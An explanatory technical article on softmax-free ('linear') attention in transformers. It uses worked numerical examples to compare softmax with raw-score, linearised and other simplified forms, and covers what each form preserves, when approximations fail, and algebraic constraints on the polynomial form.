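# Removing softmax from attention for analysis: what the softmax-free form can and cannot show about how tokens mix

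## How attention mixes tokens, and what softmax contributes

Self-attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the input of a transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, patches of an image) and represents each one by a list of numbers. For every token, attention computes a score against each token in the input, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the tokens in those proportions.

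Softmax makes attention hard to analyse by hand, so many theorists study a version without it, in which the scores themselves serve as the weights. Each attention layer is then a polynomial in its input, and questions about what the layer computes, or how training shapes it, often have exact answers. Whether those answers also hold for ordinary attention depends on which properties of softmax the analysis left out.

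### From token vectors to a weighted sum

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the token vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the $n$ positions inside the model. Attention multiplies each of them by three learned matrices. The query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ represents token $i$ as a receiver of information, the key $k_j = W_K x_j$ represents token $j$ as a possible source, and the value $v_j = W_V x_j$ is the content that token $j$ passes on if it gets any weight. The score is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because they suspected that large scores would leave softmax with almost no gradient to train on. Scores tend to grow with $d_k$, since the dot product of two random vectors with independent entries of mean zero and variance one has variance $d_k$.

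The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, so one matrix can stand for both:

$$s_{ij} = x_j^\top U x_i, \qquad U = W_K^\top W_Q / \sqrt{d_k}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote attention in this merged form to make trained models easier to interpret. They merged the value matrix with the output matrix that follows it in the same way, and the single value matrix $V$ below stands for that product. Nobody would run a model like this, since the merged matrices are large and wasteful to multiply, but the result is the same. The output for token $i$ is

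$$o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, V x_j,$$

where the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the coefficient with which token $j$ enters. $U$ governs where information comes from and $V$ governs what arrives.

Real transformers have three more features that matter later. First, a layer runs several attention heads in parallel (eight in the original model), each with its own $U$ and $V$. The usual description stacks the heads' results and multiplies by one large matrix, which Elhage and colleagues point out is equivalent to adding up the outputs of independent heads. Second, a residual connection adds this sum to the old token vector, so $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \sum_h o_i^{(h)}$. Third, models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets token $i$ draw only on tokens $j \le i$. With softmax, engineers implement the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.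 Without softmax, a score of minus infinity would not give a weight of zero, so one stops the sum at $j = i$ instead. The first token can attend only to itself, so softmax gives it a weight of exactly one, while the softmax-free weight is the token's score with itself.

### The two forms on one example

The difference between the forms lies entirely in the step from scores to weights:

$$\text{softmax:}\quad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}} \qquad\qquad \text{softmax-free:}\quad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{n}.$$

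Some authors leave out the $1/n$. If all inputs have the same length, this changes only the scale of the output, because $n$ does not depend on the content of the tokens.

Suppose a query gives three tokens scores of 2, 0 and −1, and the tokens have scalar values of 6, 3 and 9. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 8.757. Softmax gives weights of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the output is 5.78, close to the value of the best-matching token. The softmax-free weights are 0.667, 0 and −0.333, and the output is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1, which is below all three token values. The token with score zero contributes nothing, although softmax gave it 11% of the weight, and the token with the negative score subtracts 3 from the output.

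### The exponential, positivity and the row total

Softmax does three things at once, and it helps to introduce them separately. In comparing architectures, *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics* (Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the "readout map" applied to each score, which may be the exponential or the identity, from the factor that normalises the result.

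The exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, since $\alpha_{ij}/\alpha_{ik} = e^{s_{ij} - s_{ik}}$. Raising a token's score by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their weights by 2.72, whatever the original scores. The exponential also makes tokens easy to suppress, because it is close to zero for every strongly negative score. If the raw score is used as the weight instead, the weight is zero only when key and query are exactly orthogonal, and Sieber and colleagues argue that such a target is fragile to learn.

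The exponential makes every weight positive, though other functions can do this too. With positive weights, a badly matching token may contribute little, but its value is never subtracted from the output. Positivity alone does not limit the size of the output. If we keep the exponentials from the example but divide by 3 instead of by their total, the weights are 2.463, 0.333 and 0.123 and the output is 16.88, nearly twice the largest value. Theorists use forms of this kind; *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) drops the division for convenience and uses the term "denormalized attention".

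Row normalisation fixes the scale of one query's weights by dividing them by their total. On its own, it is unstable when scores can be negative. The raw scores in the example add up to 1, so dividing by the total gives weights 2, 0 and −1 and an output of 3. If the last score falls from −1 to −1.5, the total falls to 0.5, the weights become 4, 0 and −3, and the output drops to −3. As positive and negative scores come closer to cancelling, the weights grow without limit. This is a good reason to divide raw scores by the number of tokens instead, since that number is never zero.

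Because the weights are positive and each row sums to one, the weighted sum is a weighted average. The output must therefore lie in the convex hull of the values, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For plain numbers, this is the interval from the smallest to the largest, here 3 to 9. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, considered this constraint a limitation. They proved that no such average can represent the exclusive-or function, and conjectured that the constraint makes networks harder to adjust during training. They also trained small networks on synthetic tasks, including one in which the network had to point to a particular token, and compared softmax with alternatives, including one that used the raw scores as weights. Every design learned the pointing task under some settings, but the softmax models learned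 it over a narrower range of settings. A network with other nonlinear parts can therefore learn to select a token without softmax, at least at this scale.

The hull also bounds the output, whose length cannot exceed that of the longest value vector. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses the fact that the output stays within the hull to handle the case where a single exponential becomes very large. The same restriction makes it hard for a head to contribute nothing. Its output can be zero or close to it only if values pointing in opposite directions cancel or the head can draw on a near-zero value. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) therefore overstates the restriction when it says that no choice of scores yields a zero output unless the relevant values are zero. The difficulty of producing a zero output is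 relevant to attention sinks, the fixed positions that collect most of the weight in many trained models.

### Shifting, doubling and duplicating

Three small changes to the example separate the forms further.

| Change | Scores | Softmax weights | Softmax output | Softmax-free weights | Softmax-free output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, −1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 5.78 | 0.667, 0, −0.333 | 1 |
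| Add 1 to every score | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 5.78 | 1, 0.333, 0 | 7 |
| Double every score | 4, 0, −2 | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 5.95 | 1.333, 0, −0.667 | 2 |
| Duplicate every token | 2, 2, 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0.422, 0.057, 0.021 (each twice) | 5.78 | 0.333, 0, −0.167 (each twice) | 1 |

Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their total by $e^c$, and the division cancels that factor. This shift invariance needs both the exponential and the division by the row total. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) spells out that one score is therefore redundant. Subtracting the last score from all $n$ scores sets it to zero, and the remaining $n-1$ describe the same weights. Without softmax, adding $c$ to every score changes the output by $c$ times the plain average of the values, here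 1 × 6.

If all token vectors share a common part $m$, so that $x_j = m + y_j$, then every score for query $i$ contains the same term $m^\top U x_i$. Softmax cancels this term, but the softmax-free form keeps it, which adds a multiple of the average value to the output. An analysis without softmax can therefore be sensitive to a term that has no effect on ordinary attention, so it matters a lot whether the analysis assumes that tokens have mean zero.

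Doubling the scores in softmax attention raises the best match's share of the weight from 84% to 98%, and that share approaches 100% as the scores keep growing. In the softmax-free form, doubling the scores doubles the output from 1 to 2 but leaves the proportions between the weights unchanged. *Softmax Linear Attention* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a central defect of attention without softmax, since a model can no longer use a longer query vector to express confidence in one token. If each row of weights is normalized to a fixed total but the exponential is still left out, doubling the scores doesn't change the size of the output either. *Bridging the Divide* (Han, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much query length matters in a softmax model by setting the negative entries of each query to zero and rescaling the result to length one. Accuracy in image classification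 fell from 72.2% to 70.6%. Part of that drop may come from losing the negative entries, so it is only a rough estimate of the effect of query length.

Duplicating every token does not change the softmax output, because the numerator and denominator both double. The softmax-free output also stays at 1 if the divisor rises with the number of tokens, from 3 to 6. The output doubles if the divisor stays at 3 or there is no divisor. A softmax-free layer scaled for one input length can therefore be miscalibrated at another, a problem softmax avoids without adjustment.

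What happens when a single score changes is perhaps the most important difference. For softmax the derivative, in the form that *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) gives, is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(\mathbf{1}\{j=k\} - \alpha_{ik}),$$

where the bracketed indicator is one if $j = k$ and zero otherwise. Raising one score lowers every other weight, and the losses add up to the gain. In the example, a small increase in the first score raises its own weight at a rate of 0.132 and lowers the other two at rates of 0.096 and 0.035, which match the gain up to rounding. In the softmax-free form the first weight rises at a rate of one third and the others do not move. Xu and colleagues describe the softmax behaviour as competition for a fixed total: a token can lose weight because a better match has turned up elsewhere, with no change in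 its own score. The same formula accounts for the worry about vanishing gradients. After doubling, the first weight responds to its own score at a rate of only 0.020.

### Why analysts remove softmax

The competition between tokens that makes softmax useful also makes attention hard to calculate with. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, attribute the difficulty to the normalisation, which "couples tokens in a complex manner", and Boursier and Boyer call the nonlinear structure a major obstacle to theory even for a single layer.

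Removing softmax lets one reorder the sum. Without a mask,

$$o_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j^\top U x_i)\, V x_j = V C U x_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top.$$

Token $i$ receives information from the input only through the matrix $C$, which is the same for all queries. Suppose the tokens are random with mean zero and covariance $\Gamma$, and the query $x$ is a separate vector. The average output then follows directly as $V \Gamma U x$. With softmax, the average is harder to compute because every token appears in both the numerator and the denominator, which generally can't be averaged separately.

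Removing softmax also makes training easier to analyse. The output is linear in $U$ for fixed $V$ and linear in $V$ for fixed $U$, so the squared error of a single layer is a polynomial of degree four in the entries of the two matrices. With softmax, the gradient contains the attention weights, which change as $U$ changes. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a study of when transformers memorise and when they learn a rule, describes a related complication. The sharpness of softmax depends on the size of the learned matrices, with small matrices pushing the weights towards uniform. This ties the query, key and value matrices together in a way that breaks the factorisation used in the paper's proofs. The main phenomena still appeared in experiments with full softmax attention, which supports the simplification for this question but does not justify it for others.

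*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) writes the layer in a form typical of theoretical papers. The token vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the layer maps $Z$ to $Z + \frac{1}{n} P Z (Z^\top Q Z)$, where $P$ corresponds to $V$ and $Q$ to $U$. This polynomial form is smooth, but it loses softmax's ability to select high-scoring tokens. Exponentials also cause trouble for researchers who study transformers through logic and formal languages. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes how they often replace softmax with hard attention, which preserves selection by putting all the weight on the highest-scoring positions but is not smooth.

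### Two meanings of "linear attention"

Theorists usually call the softmax-free form "linear attention". The name is misleading because only the weights are linear in the scores. The output is cubic in the token vectors, so doubling all of them multiplies the output by eight. Engineers also use the same name for something else, where "linear" describes how the amount of computation grows with sequence length.

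Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. To reduce this, *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) replaces the exponential of the score with a product $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns queries and keys into vectors with positive entries. The sum over tokens can then be reordered much as above and computed once for all queries, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The method still divides by the row total, so the weights are positive and sum to one, and the output stays in the convex hull of the values. A theorem about raw scores therefore does not automatically describe this model.

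The literature blurs the distinction between the linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) and attention that uses raw scores. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines linear attention as self-attention without softmax and cites the 2020 paper for it. It also compares both versions in the same image classifier, where the 2020 design reached 73.2% accuracy, raw scores reached 73.0% and softmax reached 76.5%. On that task, removing softmax affected accuracy far more than the choice between the two kinds of linear attention.

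In the comparison by Sieber and colleagues, newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet come closer to the theorists' form by using the plain dot product and no row total. Unlike that form, they also rescale or rotate the stored keys as the text goes on. Large models now combine such layers with ordinary attention. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models place one full softmax layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, so the largest version examined has 15 softmax layers out of 60. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models of this kind, the linear layers help to build the query and the softmax layers carry out the lookup.

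## Choosing which part of softmax to remove

Theorists who find softmax too hard to calculate with can usually keep part of it. Some drop the row total and keep the exponential, others keep a row total and replace the exponential with a simpler function, and the softmax-free form drops both. The table shows the common choices applied to the earlier example, with scores of 2, 0 and −1 and token values of 6, 3 and 9. In the table, $\bar s_i$ is the mean score for query $i$, here 1/3.

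| Form | Weight $\alpha_{ij}$ | Weights in the example | Output | What it keeps from softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$ | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 5.78 | Everything |
| Raw score | $s_{ij}/n$ | 0.667, 0, −0.333 | 1 | Higher scores get higher weights |
| One plus the score | $(1+s_{ij})/n$ | 1, 0.333, 0 | 7 | Equal weights when all scores are zero |
| Linearised softmax | $(1+s_{ij}-\bar s_i)/n$ | 0.889, 0.222, −0.111 | 5 | Row sum of one, shift invariance |
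| Unnormalised exponential | $e^{s_{ij}}/n$ | 2.463, 0.333, 0.123 | 16.88 | Positive weights and their ratios |
| ReLU of the score | $\max(0, s_{ij})/n$ | 0.667, 0, 0 | 4 | No negative weights |
| Sigmoid of the score | $1/\big(n(1+e^{-s_{ij}})\big)$ | 0.294, 0.167, 0.090 | 3.07 | Positive weights |
| Softplus with row normalisation | $\log(1+e^{s_{ij}})$ over its row total | 0.679, 0.221, 0.100 | 5.64 | Positive weights, row sum of one |
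| Squared score | $s_{ij}^2/n$ | 1.333, 0, 0.333 | 11 | No negative weights |

Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*, use raw scores to study why transformers are hard to train. They wanted the simplest model that still shows the difficulties of full transformers. They also point out that on their task, linear regression from examples in the prompt, a three-layer model learns much faster without softmax. This is a reason to remove softmax, but it also means that the simplified model behaves differently from ordinary attention on the task under study.

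When raw scores serve as weights, a token's average weight is zero at the start of training, because positive and negative scores are equally likely. For a task in which a single token determines the answer, Duranthon and colleagues proved that the gradient towards the correct solution then vanishes to leading order. They therefore add one to every score, which gives each token a positive average weight and lets the model begin to learn what to read from the tokens before it has learned which token to read. The change loses nothing, because the model can make the added constant negligible by combining large scores with small values.

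ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between zero and one, both rule out negative weights while letting each token's weight depend only on its own score. A head with ReLU weights outputs exactly zero whenever no score is positive. In the table, the weights from softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, are divided by their row total, so the output is again a weighted average. These weights still lack shift invariance, since adding 1 to every score changes them to 0.603, 0.260 and 0.137.

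Dividing by the row total helps when inputs differ in length. Duranthon and colleagues found that a sigmoid-shaped function applied to each score performs worse when lengths vary, while row-normalised softplus does not. For example, when the tokens give no clue as to which one matters, the best strategy is to average them equally. Softmax does this at any length $L$, with an error of $1 - \mathbb{E}[1/L]$. One plus the score, which Duranthon and colleagues use without dividing by the length, has to use the same weight at all lengths, and its error is $1 - 1/\mathbb{E}[L]$. If lengths 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, the errors are 0.39 and 0.5. Dividing by the length of each input would also remove this difference, so the example does not prove that the full row total is necessary.

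Squared scores are still polynomial and are never negative. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, obtain them as the second-order term in the power series of the exponential, where raw scores are the first-order term. The square of a dot product is a dot product between longer vectors, which contain the products of all pairs of entries, so the sum over tokens can still be reordered. However, squaring gives a strong mismatch the same weight as an equally strong match. In the example, the token with score −1 gets a weight of 0.333, while the token with score 0 gets a weight of 0.

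### Dropping only the row total

Using the unnormalised exponential multiplies the softmax output by the row total divided by $n$, here 8.757/3 or about 2.92, which gives 16.88. The factor is positive, so the output vector keeps its direction and only its length changes.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, use this form to follow tokens through many layers. They treat the tokens as particles moving on a sphere of radius one, and in most of the analysis they set the query, key and value matrices to the identity. With softmax, token $j$ affects token $i$ with a different weight than $i$ affects $j$, because the two queries have different row totals. Replacing both totals by $n$ makes the weights symmetric. The tokens then move along the gradient of a single energy,

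$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights respond to the scores. Geshkovski and colleagues report essentially the same results for both forms, including the gathering of tokens into clusters. The sphere is important here. It keeps every score between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and the exponentials could otherwise grow out of control as the tokens lengthen.

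Mongaras and Larson tested replacements for the row total in language models of about 300 million parameters. When they kept the exponential and rescaled each output vector by its own length, the training loss closely followed that of ordinary softmax. Algebra explains part of this, because the rescaling removes any positive factor, including the row total. The experiment also shows that these models did not need the length of the softmax output. Dividing by the number of tokens instead gave a similar loss but unstable training. Replacing the exponential was much more harmful. When they applied ReLU to the queries and keys and used their dot product as the weight, the loss was clearly worse, with or without the rescaling. This differs from the ReLU row in the table, where ReLU is applied to the score itself.

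### Expanding softmax for small scores

Linearised softmax is the only polynomial form in the table that approximates softmax as a whole. If the scores are small, $e^{s_{ij}}$ is close to $1 + s_{ij}$, and the row total is close to $n(1 + \bar s_i)$. Since $1/(1+\bar s_i)$ is close to $1 - \bar s_i$, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{n}(1+s_{ij})(1-\bar s_i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_{ij} - \bar s_i\right).$$

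The last step drops the product $s_{ij}\bar s_i$, which is much smaller than either factor. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) states this expansion as a lemma. Each token's weight is $1/n$ plus a term proportional to the difference between its score and the mean score. These terms sum to zero, so the weights still sum to one. Adding a constant to every score still has no effect on the weights.

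To obtain the output, write $\bar x$ for the mean of the token vectors. The mean score is $\bar x^\top U x_i$, so the deviation from it is $(x_j - \bar x)^\top U x_i$, and

$$o_i \approx V\bar x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j V x_j (x_j - \bar x)^\top U x_i = V\left(\bar x + \hat\Gamma U x_i\right), \qquad \hat\Gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)^\top.$$

The second equality holds because the deviations $x_j - \bar x$ sum to zero, so we can also subtract $\bar x$ from the other $x_j$. The matrix $\hat\Gamma$ is the covariance of the input tokens. Linearised softmax therefore returns the plain average of the values plus a correction that depends on the query through this covariance.

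*Don't Read Everything* (2026) derives the same two quantities from the logarithm of the row total, $A(q) = \log\sum_j e^{k_j^\top q}$. The gradient of $A$ with respect to the query is the softmax-weighted average of the keys, and its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the keys under the softmax weights. At $q = 0$ all weights are equal, so these become the ordinary mean and covariance. For small $q$, the gradient is approximately this mean plus this covariance times $q$. As the query grows, the softmax weights change and the covariance changes with them, but linearised softmax still uses the covariance for equal weights.

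For a causal mask, *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) expands each row separately, replacing $n$ with the number of tokens the query can attend to and taking the mean over only those tokens. Every position then has its own mean and covariance, so a single matrix no longer applies to all queries.

### Covariance and second moment

The softmax-free output was $V C U x_i$, with $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top$. This matrix is the second moment of the tokens, which measures their spread around zero, whereas the covariance measures their spread around the mean. The two differ by the mean multiplied by its own transpose:

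$$\text{linearised softmax:}\quad V\left(\bar x + \hat\Gamma U x_i\right) \qquad\qquad \text{softmax-free:}\quad V\left(\hat\Gamma + \bar x \bar x^\top\right) U x_i.$$

Unlike linearised softmax, the softmax-free form omits the plain average $V\bar x$ and does not centre the scores. Subtracting its output from that of linearised softmax leaves $(1 - \bar s_i)\,V\bar x$. In the example, the mean score is 1/3 and the average value is 6, so the difference is 4, which matches the outputs of 5 for linearised softmax and 1 for the softmax-free form. Using one plus the score restores the plain average but does not centre the scores, so the output overshoots linearised softmax by $\bar s_i V \bar x = 2$.

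If the tokens have mean zero, $V\bar x$ is zero and both outputs equal $V\hat\Gamma U x_i$. Small scores alone are not enough to make them agree. For scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.1 and the same values, softmax gives 5.91 and linearised softmax gives 5.90, while raw scores give 0.10. An author who justifies raw scores as "softmax for small scores" therefore also assumes, perhaps without saying so, that the tokens are centred or that something else supplies the average.

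Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, chose linearised softmax partly for this reason. They study in-context learning, in which a model solves a new task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. They regard a shift in the input mean between training and use as a critical failure mode of raw-score attention. They also wanted to study the temperature $\tau$, which divides every score before softmax. In linearised softmax, as in softmax itself, a high temperature shrinks the deviations and leaves equal weights, whereas with raw scores it shrinks all the weights to zero. The linearised output is a constant plus a term proportional to $1/\tau$, so the squared error is quadratic in $1/\tau$, which gives an explicit formula for the best temperature.

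Demir and Doğan say that linearised softmax responds to temperature in nearly the same way as softmax, but this is true only when the temperature is high enough. Halving the temperature in the example doubles the scores to 4, 0 and −2. Softmax then puts 98% of the weight on the first token, while linearised softmax gives weights of 1.444, 0.111 and −0.556.

### How quickly the approximation fails

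For scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.1, the linearised weights are 0.389, 0.322 and 0.289, and the exact ones are 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289. For the scores in the table, which are ten times as large, the last weight is −0.111 instead of 0.042. The largest error rises from 0.002 to 0.153, by a factor of about 65. For small scores, the leading part of the error is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left[(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)^2 - v_i\right],$$

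where $v_i$ is the variance of the scores for query $i$. The error thus depends on how far the scores lie apart and not on their size as such. If all scores equal 100, both forms give equal weights and the error is zero. Once a score falls more than 1 below the mean, its linearised weight is negative, and the output may leave the convex hull of the values.

How close together the scores are depends on how the model scales them. *How Does Attention Help?* studies attention that has no learned matrices and divides the dot products by the number of vector entries $d$. The scores are then of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the expansion becomes more accurate as $d$ grows. Standard attention divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ instead, which keeps the spread of random scores near 1 whatever the dimension, so high dimension alone does not justify the expansion there.

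Adding further terms of the power series has limited benefit. *HLA* (2026), a proposal for more efficient attention, compares the exponential with its series cut off after the second and fourth powers. The exponential gives a score of −6 about 8,000 times less weight than a score of 3. The truncated series rise again for strongly negative scores, so they give −6 about 1.5 and 1.9 times as much weight as 3. Scores in the paper's experiment had a standard deviation of 3, so such values do occur. Mongaras and Larson needed powers up to the tenth before the difference from softmax in their language models became negligible. For keys with 64 entries, the tenth power involves about $10^{18}$ products of entries, so a series that long offers no practical simplification.

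### Imitating a softmax-free head with softmax

The relation also works in reverse: softmax attention can imitate a softmax-free head. The basic method is to multiply the score matrix by a small number $\varepsilon$ and the value matrix by $1/\varepsilon$. Small scores make the expansion accurate, and large values restore the size of the output, which Smart and colleagues show to be

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}V\bar x + V\hat\Gamma U x_i + O(\varepsilon).$$

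The covariance term has the right size, but the plain-average term grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the tokens are independent draws with mean zero, their average has length of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a long enough prompt keeps that term small.

A second head can also subtract the constant part of the weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) considers two softmax heads with small scores and the same value matrix. Each head's weights are close to one plus its scores, up to a common factor, and the ones cancel when the model subtracts one head from the other. If the first head has scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.1 and the second has the opposite scores, half the difference between their exact softmax weights is 0.055, −0.011 and −0.044. These are almost exactly the centred scores divided by three, whereas the raw scores divided by three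 are 0.067, 0 and −0.033. The paper's derivation leaves out this centring because it assumes that the value matrix can absorb the row totals. A pair of softmax heads computes with the covariance, so it matches a softmax-free head only if the tokens have mean zero.

Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, remove the centring as well, by adding one token to the input. They needed this result because they had designed a transformer that simulates the training of a smaller one, and some of the larger transformer's layers had no softmax. The extra token has a value of zero and a score of $-2\log\varepsilon$, so its exponential is $\varepsilon^{-2}$. This dominates the row total and makes it nearly constant. Each ordinary token then has a weight of about $\varepsilon^2(1 + \varepsilon s_{ij})$. Multiplying the values by $\varepsilon^{-3}$ turns this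 into $1/\varepsilon + s_{ij}$, and a second set of heads with equal weights subtracts the $1/\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the scores 2, 0 and −1, the construction recovers 1.989, −0.030 and −1.025. It does this by putting 99.97% of the weight on the extra token, multiplying the values by a million and subtracting 100 from each result. For bounded inputs and parameters, the theorem guarantees an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with twice as many heads, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The permitted $\varepsilon$ falls with the square of the input length. For 1,000 tokens, it is around one millionth, up to a constant factor, even if all bounds equal one. Single-precision arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, so at that $\varepsilon$ a score of 1 would be accurate to roughly one digit.

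These constructions prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. They also show that a larger softmax layer can approximate anything a softmax-free layer can compute, but softmax attention may still be able to compute things that a softmax-free layer cannot.

Evidence from trained models is mixed. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-headed softmax layer on regression tasks and found the predicted cancellation. The unwanted entries of the two score matrices had almost exactly opposite signs after scaling by the heads' output weights. Adding the second head improved performance sharply, but the layer still had difficulty matching a step of gradient descent, which a single softmax-free head can carry out. Ahn and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that two softmax heads recover the performance of one softmax-free head.

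Smart and colleagues trained a softmax head to denoise a vector using 500 clean samples from the same source. When the samples came from a random subspace, the head learned a score matrix about a third the size of its softmax-free counterpart's and a correspondingly larger value matrix. They explain this with the small-score expansion, but their stated settings imply scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is not very small. The Gaussian samples probably also contribute to the result, since Boursier and Boyer show that softmax acts as a linear map on long Gaussian prompts even when scores are not small. When the samples came from eight clusters instead, the same kind of head kept its value matrix near the identity. It learned large scores, around 5 for tokens from the right cluster, because the task was to pick out a cluster.

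### Matching the form to the question

Raw scores are reasonable for studying training if the tokens have mean zero and the inputs have equal length. Ahn and colleagues drew their inputs from distributions centred on zero. Their model reproduced the large advantage of the Adam optimiser over plain stochastic gradient descent, and the occasional extreme gradients that other researchers had measured in full transformers. Using one plus the score is safer if the analysis starts from random parameters, because the gradient for raw scores may vanish there.

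Linearised softmax is better when the mean of the tokens can change or when the question is about temperature. It needs little extra algebra, since the output has one more vector and the covariance replaces the second moment. The analyst should still check the spread of the scores, especially after training, which can move a head out of the range where the expansion holds.

In an analysis of how tokens move through many layers, the unnormalised exponential preserves the direction of each update but requires some control over the length of the token vectors. To test whether competition between tokens causes an effect, one can apply the same positive function to the scores and compare the results with and without dividing by the row total. Comparing raw scores with softmax would not answer that question, because raw scores also lack the exponential and can be negative.

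Softmax can be simplified least when the question is how attention selects one token from many. In the comparison by Duranthon and colleagues, even row-normalised softplus fell further behind softmax as the inputs got longer. Softplus grows only linearly at large scores, which is too slow for one relevant token to outweigh many irrelevant ones.

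## What the polynomial form reveals about the weights

Each term in the softmax-free output $VCUx_i$ is a product of two entries of some token $x_j$, one entry of the query token $x_i$, one entry of $U$ and one entry of $V$. Each output entry is therefore a cubic polynomial in the tokens, and its coefficients are simple enough that one can often work backwards from the function to the weights. Leaving out the factor $1/n$ turns $C$ into $G = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$, which is easier to work with here.

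For tokens of $d$ entries, $G$ has only $d(d+1)/2$ different entries, however long the input, and the layer cannot distinguish contexts that have the same $G$. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the identity matrix, and so do (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), up to rounding. A query therefore receives the same output from both pairs, whatever the weights. The layer also cannot distinguish a context token from its negative, whereas softmax attention can generally make both distinctions.

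### One layer written out

Suppose the input consists of a query $x = (x_1, x_2)$ and one other token $y = (y_1, y_2)$. For a single output entry, $V$ is a row $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and the output is

$$(v \cdot x)(x^\top U x) + (v \cdot y)(y^\top U x).$$

Multiplying out the second part gives

$$c_1 y_1^2 x_1 + c_2 y_1 y_2 x_1 + c_3 y_2^2 x_1 + c_4 y_1^2 x_2 + c_5 y_1 y_2 x_2 + c_6 y_2^2 x_2,$$

$$c_1 = v_1u_{11},\quad c_2 = v_1u_{21} + v_2u_{11},\quad c_3 = v_2u_{21},$$
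$$c_4 = v_1u_{12},\quad c_5 = v_1u_{22} + v_2u_{12},\quad c_6 = v_2u_{22}.$$

The first part is the same polynomial with $y$ replaced by $x$, which gives $c_1x_1^3 + (c_2+c_4)x_1^2x_2 + (c_3+c_5)x_1x_2^2 + c_6x_2^3$. The output has ten terms, but the six numbers $c_1, \dots, c_6$ determine all their coefficients. In particular, how the query attends to the other token determines how it attends to itself.

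No term contains entries from three different tokens, however long the input. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) gives a formula for the number of terms that can occur. By this formula, if each token has two entries, all possible cubic terms can occur with two tokens, but only 4.4% of them can occur with 100.

### Relations between the coefficients

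The six coefficients are not independent either. Alexandr and colleagues show that they must satisfy

$$(c_2c_4 - c_1c_5)(c_3c_5 - c_2c_6) = (c_3c_4 - c_1c_6)^2.$$

Substituting the weights confirms this. The three brackets become $-v_1^2\det U$, $-v_2^2\det U$ and $-v_1v_2\det U$, so both sides equal $v_1^2v_2^2(\det U)^2$. For example, if $v = (1, 2)$ and $U$ has rows (3, 1) and (0, 1), the coefficients are 3, 6, 0, 1, 3 and 2, and both sides equal 36. If $c_5$ were 4 instead of 3, the left side would be 72 and the right side would still be 36, so no choice of weights could produce that function.

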